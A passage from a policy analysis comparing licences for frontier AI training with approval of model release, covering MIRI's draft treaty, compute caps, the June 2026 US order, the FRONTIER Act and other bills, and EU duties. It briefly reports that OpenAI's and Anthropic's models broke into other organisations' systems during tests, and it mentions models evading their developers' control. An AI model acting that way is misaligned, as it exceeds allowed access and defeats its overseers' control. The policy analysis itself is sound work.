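Now suppose that the regulator tests the finished model, catches 80% of the dangerous ones and approves all the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it allows the release of 92, of which two are dangerous:

−1 + (0.92 × 5) − (0.02 × 40) = 2.8

The review is worth $2.8 billion per run before counting the safe models it will wrongly refuse, each of which costs $5 billion in lost benefits. Since 90% of models are safe, refusing every safe one would cost an average of $4.5 billion per run. The review would therefore lose its whole gain only if it refused about 62% of safe models (2.8 ÷ 4.5).

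That margin shrinks if the tests are worse. A review that catches only 30% of dangerous models gains $1.05 billion, and refusing about 23% of safe models would wipe out that gain. A regulator that refused models at random would do harm, because the average model in this example is worth releasing.

Delay reduces the gain further. Fable 5.1 came out twelve weeks after Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, matched or beat it on some coding tests at about half the cost per task. If Fable 5 had been held for a six-month review, it could have had little advantage left by the time it was released. If every developer had to wait equally long, none would fall behind the others, but customers would still get the benefits later and developers outside the scheme could catch up.

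Some harm may also happen before release, through theft of the model or the developer's own use of it. If this accounts for a quarter of the $40 billion, the regulator prevents only the remaining $30 billion when it refuses to approve a dangerous model's release. Each row of the table adds one of these problems to those above it.

| Assumption | Expected value per run, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 0 |
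| A second review catches 80% of dangerous models | 2.80 |
| The review also refuses 10% of safe models | 2.35 |
| Waiting costs 20% of the benefits of each release | 1.52 |
| A quarter of the harm happens before release | 0.72 |

The review is still worth having in the last row, but it loses about three quarters of its value. If $35 billion of the harm happened before release, even a review with no delay and no wrong refusals would add nothing, because refusing to release a dangerous model would prevent $5 billion of harm but also give up $5 billion of benefits. The regulator would then have to rely on the training approval to refuse the run or demand better security.

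A second review also affects which training runs are worth approving. If release is approved in advance, the run in the original example breaks even when 10% of models are dangerous. If a second review catches 80% of dangerous models and causes no delay or wrong refusals, the run breaks even at about 33%. A regulator that can refuse release later can therefore permit more training, provided that most of the harm would come after release. Developers might prefer that to a stricter decision at the start.

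All of this depends on someone being able to estimate the share of dangerous models and how often tests catch them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can do so yet. A regulator could start by measuring how often testers find abilities deliberately planted in models, but that would be of little use for dangers nobody had thought of.

### Refusing a finished model

Critics object that a late refusal wastes the $1 billion the developer has already spent, but approving the model would not bring that money back. In the example, refusing a dangerous model avoids $40 billion of harm and forgoes $5 billion in benefits, regardless of what the training run cost.

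The objection has more force before training, when investors decide whether to pay for the run. If the developer keeps the full $5 billion, it breaks even with a one-in-five chance of approval. If it keeps only $1.5 billion, because most of the benefit goes to customers, it needs a two-in-three chance to break even. At the table's rates of wrong refusal and delay, 83% of models reach the market and each loses 20% of its value. A developer keeping $1.5 billion could then expect to earn back almost exactly what it spent, so it might not start a run that would benefit society. Publishing the release criteria before training, which supporters of a single approval also recommend, would help investors judge the risk.

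A refusal also doesn't have to be final. Belfield's regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training on different data. As Fable and Mythos show, a regulator could also refuse general release while allowing a restricted version for vetted users. The developer would lose some revenue but keep part of the value of its investment.

A developer that can't release its model may try to recover the money it spent on training by using the model internally. Most of the proposals don't specify whether "deployment" includes use by the developer's own staff. If it doesn't, refusing release could lead the developer to use a dangerous model internally, where outsiders would find it harder to observe. To prevent this, the training licence would need its own limits on internal deployment.

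A second objection is that regulators rarely refuse finished products, so the second approval would be a formality. If officials in the original example identified 80% of dangerous models but refused only a quarter of those, the gain would fall from $2.8 billion to $0.7 billion. Regulators do face pressure to approve finished products, as the dissenting judges in the 1961 reactor case warned.

But a count of refusals can mislead. Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies test more when they expect the regulator to set a higher bar than they would set themselves. Many drugs fail before they reach the market, and the public hears little about them. Drug companies also want the regulator to think well of them because their future profits depend on further approvals. Frontier developers that release several models a year would have a similar reason to cooperate. A low refusal rate could therefore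 mean either that developers withdraw bad models early or that the regulator gives in. Telling which requires knowing how many models developers changed or abandoned because of the review.

Officials who are reluctant to refuse may approve a product in return for promises of further study. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 later studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. This is a reason to require the important tests before release, while the developer still needs the regulator's permission.

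The designs differ in how well they keep the release decision independent of the training decision. Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, countries that had no part in approving the run can refuse deployment within their own borders, and they have less reason to care about the money already spent. ControlAI and Belfield leave both decisions to a national regulator, which could create some of the same independence by assigning release to staff who did not work on the training licence. The licence could also state that it creates no expectation of release. On Mark and Scher's reading of American law, that wording would weaken a developer's legal claim if the regulator later refused release.

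## The case for an international body that controls only training

Governments could also let an international body decide which large training runs may go ahead, and leave each country to decide what people on its territory may do with the finished models.

The closest published draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. The draft, written out article by article, goes well beyond training in some places, but it leaves most decisions about using, selling and publishing models to national governments.

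### Why stop at training

Large training runs are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI chip in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 15,600 H100s to finish the imagined run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 such chips. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

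Deployment is a more sensitive subject for states. One government may want a model in its schools that another would ban for its answers about politics, and neither is likely to let a foreign official decide. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, Aguirre (2025) similarly separates international from national questions. He wants states to agree on what nobody may develop, because a developer can escape a national ban by moving, but thinks individual jurisdictions can manage some of the other issues.

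Members of a treaty also need to be able to check that the others comply. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. An inspector looking for training runs needs to know what kind of computation the chips are doing, but one looking for misuse might have to read what people ask the model.

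### Which runs the MIRI draft allows

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day.

The agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The imagined run is 120 times that limit, and even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded it.

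A developer needs permission for a training run that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Its government first sends the technical body a report with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the facility, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and give written permission. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

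Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. To stop developers from doing larger ones in secret, members must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The technical body can make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even for runs large enough to be banned.

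The limits are low enough to weaken the argument that training is easy to detect. A developer could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days with about 130 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, and expect finding one to be quite difficult below 100. Satellites and electricity bills might expose the imagined run, but a run just over the banned limit could fit in an ordinary building. The draft therefore also has to provide for tracking chips from the factory onwards, protecting whistleblowers and carrying out inspections at 24 hours' notice.

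*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave the work to an agency under a 15-member council that would take most decisions by majority. Under Article IV, if the agency did not respond within 30 days, that counted as approval, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. Both versions ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and let the international body request the final model.

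The later version requires the two signatures instead of treating silence as approval. A slow agency can no longer let a dangerous run through by accident, but either of two rival governments can now block the other's research by withholding its signature. This veto is a large concession from states that supposedly won't let foreigners decide what their citizens may use, and it applies even to a run only slightly larger than 16 chips could finish in a week.

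### What the draft says about finished models

Developers could keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have published weights, and the commentary on the draft concedes that nobody can feasibly stop people from using them.

Changing those models is more restricted. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which needs permission above 10^22 FLOP and is illegal above 10^23. If the imagined model already existed, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives the amount of text that a customer could use for fine-tuning without permission:

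10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 billion tokens

The Stanford researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA cheaply in 2023 used far less than 10^22 FLOP. The absolute ban is still strict by current standards, because it starts at 1/400 of the compute at which the European Commission would treat someone who modifies the imagined model as a provider in their own right. Better prompts don't count as training, because they leave the weights unchanged.

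The articles contain no rule on selling access to a model or publishing its weights. A developer that trained a model within the limits could publish it unless its own government objected.

The draft covers deployment directly in Article I, which forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article XII lets members act against anyone about to develop or deploy it, starting with sanctions and allowing sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. These provisions would not help a regulator decide whether an ordinary frontier model is safe enough to sell, because the definition covers only the most extreme ability and the draft describes no test for it.

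Article XIII comes closer to a release review because it lets the technical body test models trained within the limits, but the body uses the results to decide whether the limits need revising. If it found that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP was unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, it could pause similar runs and lower the threshold, but the draft gives it no clear power to keep that model off the market.

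### Telling training from use

Article VII requires monitoring of chips even if they only run models. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show how the operator of a declared facility uses them. The technical body could also repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the body can't rule out prohibited training, the operator has to switch the chips off.

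One way to restrict training without restricting deployment is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Slow cables would therefore let a company serve customers but make large training runs impractical. Reinforcement learning may narrow this difference, because much of the work consists of running the model on practice tasks before adjusting it according to the results.

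So the draft monitors deployment to make sure it isn't training, and does not check whether a permitted service is helping a criminal. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through use alone. They say that if developers had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm when run, governments would also have to control use, which would be more invasive.

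That condition looks harder to meet in late 2026, given the help that Mythos 5.1 could offer a weapon-maker and the break-in at Hugging Face. Both cases concern models that a training treaty signed now would leave in use, although neither shows that running an existing model could cause a global catastrophe.

### Two other compute caps

Other proposals built around compute limits do more about deployment than MIRI's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, but its treaty would ban the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the limit as well as their development. The treaty makes no exception for existing models, so members would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling in 2023 and had trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP,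 each state would require developers and users to follow safeguards such as outside audits. Members would also rehearse emergency responses, including cutting off internet access to a dangerous model.

Aguirre would permit much larger runs. He proposes capping the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP and a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. Countries would impose the caps themselves under an international agreement. Below the caps, developers would need licences for both development and deployment, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. International agencies might eventually review the safety cases.

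| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP in total |
| Runs below the ban | US and Chinese permission from 10^22 FLOP | National safeguards from 10^21 FLOP | Licences based on capability |
| Running a model | Allowed on monitored chips | Banned if training used over 10^24 FLOP | At most 10^20 FLOP per second |
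| Selling or publishing a model | National decision | Transfer banned if training used over 10^24 FLOP | Deployment licence, perhaps with international review |

Aguirre and MIRI also disagree about how much of the enforcement the chips themselves can do. Aguirre would have each chip perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until it receives new permission. He thinks the relevant chips already have the security features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues expect owners could get around current features, and estimate that more secure ones are two to five years away. If Aguirre is right, a treaty could work with little more than automatic reports from the hardware. Otherwise, foreign inspectors would need regular access to commercial data centres, and fewer states would probably agree to join.

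### Better algorithms and longer thinking

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The imagined run is 120 times over MIRI's limit. If the trend continued, a run at the limit would match its abilities after:

log 120 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.4 years

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Aguirre admits that if the most capable systems improve as quickly as image recognition has, a computation limit would not stay useful for long.

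The obvious reply is to keep lowering the limit. On that trend, the threshold in MIRI's ban would have to fall from 10^24 to about 10^23 FLOP in two years to hold ability constant. Miotti's treaty provides for this with a review at least once a year. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China can each veto that approval. The veto also stops either country from loosening the rules alone, but a country that wants more freedom would only have to block each reduction and wait.

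MIRI's other reply is to slow algorithmic progress. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues dislike having to restrict research but think that a training limit would fail without it. Their reasoning is sound if algorithms keep improving as they have, but restricting research undercuts the promise of a short list of duties, because finding out what several thousand specialists are working on is much more intrusive than counting chips.

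Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, as OpenAI began to do with its o-series models. A limit on training doesn't cover that computation, whereas Aguirre's speed limit does. Aguirre's limit is high, though. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so at 10^20 FLOP per second it could produce 50 million tokens per second. One user receiving 50 tokens per second would use a millionth of the allowance. The cap could restrain a huge group of AI agents working together, but it wouldn't prevent one person from getting help with a weapon.

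### Deployment across borders

If one country refuses to let a developer publish the imagined model but another allows it, people in both countries can download the weights once they are online. A paid service leaves the host government more control, but customers can still use the model to attack a hospital's computers abroad. The host might tolerate this because it gets the investment and tax revenue while other countries suffer much of the harm. Aguirre argues for international agreement on development because developers can move, and the same reasoning applies to release.

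Leaving release to national governments is less of a problem in MIRI's draft because the draft bans frontier training runs instead of approving them. If an international body licensed such runs but had no control over the resulting models, every member would depend on the release rules of the most permissive member.

Models trained before the ban would remain a problem, as would small models trained on their outputs. The draft's main leverage over countries that stay outside is that members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. But those countries could still rent chips over the internet from inside member states, where monitors would be looking for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also cut outsiders off from rented chips or AI services. That would fill part of the gap by regulating deployment.

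A training treaty could instead require each member to regulate release to a minimum standard, while the international body ruled only on training. Miotti's text partly does this by making each state responsible for regulating developers whose activities could threaten national or global security. Governments would keep most of their freedom to decide what their citizens may use, and could choose whether to recognise one another's approvals. The minimum standard would have to cover open-weight release, because no other member could undo it.

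### What the United States and China have agreed so far

MIRI does not expect governments to sign its draft straight away. MIRI's *Summary* describes a path that starts with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would limit training after they had tested ways to verify the limits.

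After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange planned by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

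An incident channel fits the early part of MIRI's path. It also suggests that rival governments may find it easier to start by addressing harm from existing models than by limiting the training of new ones, although a warning channel requires much less of them than a treaty would.

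## The case for regulating release and leaving training free

Supporters of regulating release alone would let a developer start any training run without permission. Public control would begin when the developer is about to let other people use the model. Most American measures on frontier AI in 2026 focus mainly on release, although some also cover training. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December.

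### Why leave training free

A training run is an experiment, and its results do not reach outsiders until the developer releases or deploys the model. A common argument for regulating AI's uses, described in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), is that developers should be free to experiment without licences and dense technical standards. A licensing body would have to judge research before anyone had seen the results, and it might favour methods it already knew. MIRI's draft treaty makes that preference explicit, as its inspectors would allow only code that uses methods on an approved list.

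American constitutional law gives this argument some support. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. If they are right, a government could defend a rule about finished models more easily than a rule about how engineers may train them.

Freedom of research is a weaker objection to a licence that covers only the largest training runs. A university laboratory will not come near the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so it would never have to apply. Mondaq (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lawmakers would have to keep raising the threshold to keep the licence narrow.

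Licensing also takes time. The imagined run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 15,600 H100 chips for 90 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $67 million, and every 30 days of waiting with the chips reserved would add another $22 million. A developer could avoid most of that added cost by applying early or by using the chips for other work while it waits. Changes of plan would be harder to handle. Developers restart failed runs from earlier checkpoints and try techniques that turn out not to help, and a licence would have to define which of these changes need a new application.

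Supporters of regulating only release also point out that a regulator has better evidence once the model exists. This is a good reason to review a model before release, but supporters of separate approvals make the same argument and still want a training licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably do so during training, when developers find them hardest to assess. If they are right, a forecast made before the run is a poor basis for refusing it, but a dangerous model may also exist for some time before a release rule gives anyone outside the company a reason to examine it.

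The case for leaving training free therefore depends mainly on the burden of licensing and the value of open-ended research, which have to outweigh what a licence could add before the run, such as a check that the developer can protect the weights from theft.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability, which agencies measure with classified benchmarks. The order sets no compute threshold.

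A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. It may then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and work with those officials to choose the partners. This first, limited release may come well before the public gets the model.

The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. That list includes release as well as development, so the order sets no binding rules on release. But the clause means only that this section creates no licensing power. Congress could still create one, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

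Accounts differ on whether the White House weakened the executive order before signing. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) mentions reports of an earlier draft with 90-day reviews, which the White House shelved in May after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the draft postponed in late May as nearly identical to the final order.

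Officials soon went beyond the voluntary scheme. That June they used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The roundup quotes Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI. He complained that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". His complaint supports putting release rules in a statute, where developers can read them before they build. In mid-November MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, still described the order's scheme as voluntary.

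### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft that they later split into separate bills. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but let them regulate use. AI Central sees this as part of a wider American pattern of regulating how people use AI but not how developers build it.

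That reading fits the limits on the states better than it fits the federal rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026), which contains the safety provisions, gives developers duties while they are still training. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts such a run.

The bill does not require approval for a training run. But a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model until it has filed a disclosure statement with a new under secretary of commerce and paid a fee. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and officials cannot reject it on the grounds that a run looks dangerous. A developer that carried out a 90-day run without filing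 would owe only $900,000, less than 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion run.

The developer has to publish a report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk before or at release. It has to publish another after a "substantial modification", a significant change in how it deploys the model that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples include offering fine-tuning and releasing the weights. Each requires its own disclosure, but the developer doesn't need permission for either.

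The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would report whether the developer's safeguards keep the expected benefits of its models above their catastrophic risks, taking account of probability and size. In the earlier invented example, releasing a model brings $5 billion in benefits and a dangerous model causes $40 billion in harm. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, release passes this test when:

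5 − 40p > 0, so p < 12.5%

A model with a 20% chance of being dangerous would have an expected value of −$3 billion, so the evaluator should recommend changes. The developer would then have to explain what it plans to do. Later regulations might require some corrections, but the bill does not require the evaluator's agreement before release.

The bill's strongest power does apply to training. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to only some users or uses. It would also cover fine-tuned versions and any later model trained substantially on the original's outputs, unless the order excluded them.

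A provisional order could come before the full finding and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

"Imminent" also covers more than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. On a literal reading, a 20% chance of $40 billion in damage from a cyberattack might qualify. Under this power, a developer may train and release a model unless the secretary intervenes, whereas a licensing system would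 require it to wait for a decision.

### A mandatory review with a deadline

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, said in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the June order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

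MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying substantially modified versions. Developers would also provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

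This comes closest to a release approval without a training licence. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also have made deployment conditional on a federal testing programme, this one at the Department of Energy.

Gottheimer's bill lets a developer deploy a model anyway if the government doesn't finish its review in time. This protects developers from an agency that delays without deciding, but it makes the review's value depend on whether the NSA has enough staff to meet the deadline. In the earlier example, a review that caught 80% of dangerous models was worth $2.8 billion per run. If the NSA missed the deadline for a quarter of models and developers released them unreviewed, the average gain would fall to $2.1 billion.

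The time limits also matter to developers. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were released twelve weeks apart. At that pace, a 30-day review would take up about a third of the time between versions and a 60-day review about 70%, though the old version could stay on sale during the review. The bill's effect would depend heavily on how regulators defined a substantial modification. A narrow definition could let a series of small updates through without review, while a broad one could take up all of the NSA's time for reviews.

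### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei responded to the June order by calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block high-risk deployments. He wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett.

By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to a Reuters summary of a Politico report carried by CNA, a Singapore news channel. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it could foresee an imminent risk of a disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Self-improvement, which was on Amodei's June list, is not one of these grounds, although a model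 that improved itself could still qualify if it evaded its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would review developers periodically and notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal body could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures for harm, but lets the commerce secretary issue an order first and defend it in court afterwards.

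Requiring a judge protects developers against arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after June. It could also make the power hard to use. If a judge required proof that harm was more likely than not, a model with a 40% chance of causing $40 billion in harm would stay on the market, even though its expected value in the example is −$11 billion. Anthropic would itself be subject to the law, so it is unsurprising that it prefers a high bar.

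Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The law firm notes that the Anthropic framework behind the bill would cover only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

| Measure | To start training | Before release | Who could stop a model |
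|---|---|---|---|
| June order | No requirement | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No new power |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers register | Developer publishes a report | Commerce secretary, including during training |
| American AI Security Act | No permission | NSA review of 30 days, or 60 if extended | NSA, by making recommendations within the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | No permission | Developer tests for serious risks | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

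### State laws and the November elections

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, none of which requires permission to train or release one. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Mondaq. They require developers to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, and the largest developers must also publish safety frameworks. Only the Illinois act, signed on 6 July, requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. It requires the transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Lori Trahan's office names these three laws as the main targets of the FRONTIER Act's clause overriding state rules (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

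The elections in November made that clause less likely to survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, which would extend the bill further into development.

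The timetable has also slipped. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Even then, Democrats will not be able to pass a strict law alone, because they lack the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump rejected AI leaders' calls for stronger rules in September. It also lists a separate bill that would require developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down. A law before 2029 would probably need Republican votes. Outside audits have support from both large developers and safety advocates, and mandatory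 approval of training or release is further from becoming law.

### European duties that start during training

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties throughout a model's life but never requires approval. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will cross 10^25 FLOP, so the deadline can fall before training ends. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and protect the models against theft. This work must begin before the product is ready, because the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run.

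Other duties matter mainly when the developer places the model on the European market. By then, it needs documentation for companies that will build on the model and a public summary of the training data. The developer can start selling without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

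The European approach shows that a government can oversee training without licensing it. Officials learn of a large run early, and the developer must manage the risks from the start. But the law gives officials no routine opportunity to refuse the run, and by the time they discover that a developer has breached its security duties, it may already have lost the weights.

### Regulating the company

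Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount, instead of making training or release the trigger. They expect this to cover five to ten firms in the United States. The rules would address the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects new algorithms and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to model-based rules is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1 became much better at mathematics and programming by reasoning before it answered, and it improved further when it had more time to think. The much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in those fields a few months later, although its training probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. Post-training once took about 1% of a model's training compute, but they cite estimates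 of 10% to 20% for newer models.

How to measure training compute is open to dispute. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and a law would have to say whether that computation counts towards the second model's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a regulated model discovering a more efficient design, which the developer uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. A rule based on company spending would cover the successor without regulators having to determine where its design came from. It would also remove the incentive to trim a run to just below a compute threshold.

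Under company regulation, a developer's duties would apply before a training run, during it, while staff use the model and after release, so there would be no gap between a training approval and a release approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be. A government could require the company to report its risks, or it could license the company and withdraw the licence if its security was poor.

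But someone would still have to decide whether a particular model may be sold or its weights published. If the company decides, under procedures that officials supervise, then release is free in the same sense that training is. If officials decide, the company's licence once again requires approval for releases. Company regulation works best against risks that come from how a laboratory operates, such as weak security. It is less suited to a small firm that produces a dangerous model cheaply, because that firm might never reach the spending threshold.

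The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework combine the two methods, using model size to identify frontier developers and company size to decide which of them face the heavier duties. This exempts small firms from the stricter rules but retains the weaknesses of a compute threshold, because a rich company whose models all stay below the threshold is not covered.

### Models that never leave the company

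Critics of release regulation object that a developer can do a great deal with a model it never releases. Smith noted the same problem with deployment-only licences. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer's own use does not count. It also excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of this general kind, before or apart from any release.

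Defenders can answer that governments should regulate internal use directly. Officials would not learn from a training licence alone what a company's staff do with a model six months later. The FRONTIER Act would regulate internal use, despite its narrow definition of deployment. It would require large developers to publish a procedure for deciding whether to use a model internally. They would also have to send the government a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. Outside evaluators would examine internal use at the largest companies, and the secretary could suspend it. Anthropic's draft also covers both the use and the release of a model.

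This is a good answer to the objection that release rules must ignore internal use, but quarterly reports are slow for this industry. At Anthropic's pace, a developer could use a model internally, including to help build the next one, and retire it before the first summary was due. Officials would learn about the risk in time only if an evaluator or an employee reported it. A stricter version would require a risk assessment before staff first use a new model for sensitive work, such as research on its successor.

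Theft is harder to deal with under a release rule. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to describe how they secure their weights, but a company that has just become a large developer gets at least 90 days to publish its framework. If starting the imagined 90-day run brought the company under the rules, it could finish training before it had to disclose how it would protect the weights. Congress could close this gap by requiring the security plan before the run starts. If an official also had to accept the plan, the developer would need permission to train.

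## How developers' safety frameworks separate development from deployment

Several developers already put conditions on their own training runs in published safety frameworks, which link dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards it needs. Three American states require the largest developers to publish such a framework, but no official has to approve it. Lawmakers can still learn from the frameworks, because in 2026 OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule to a real model for the first time.

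### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

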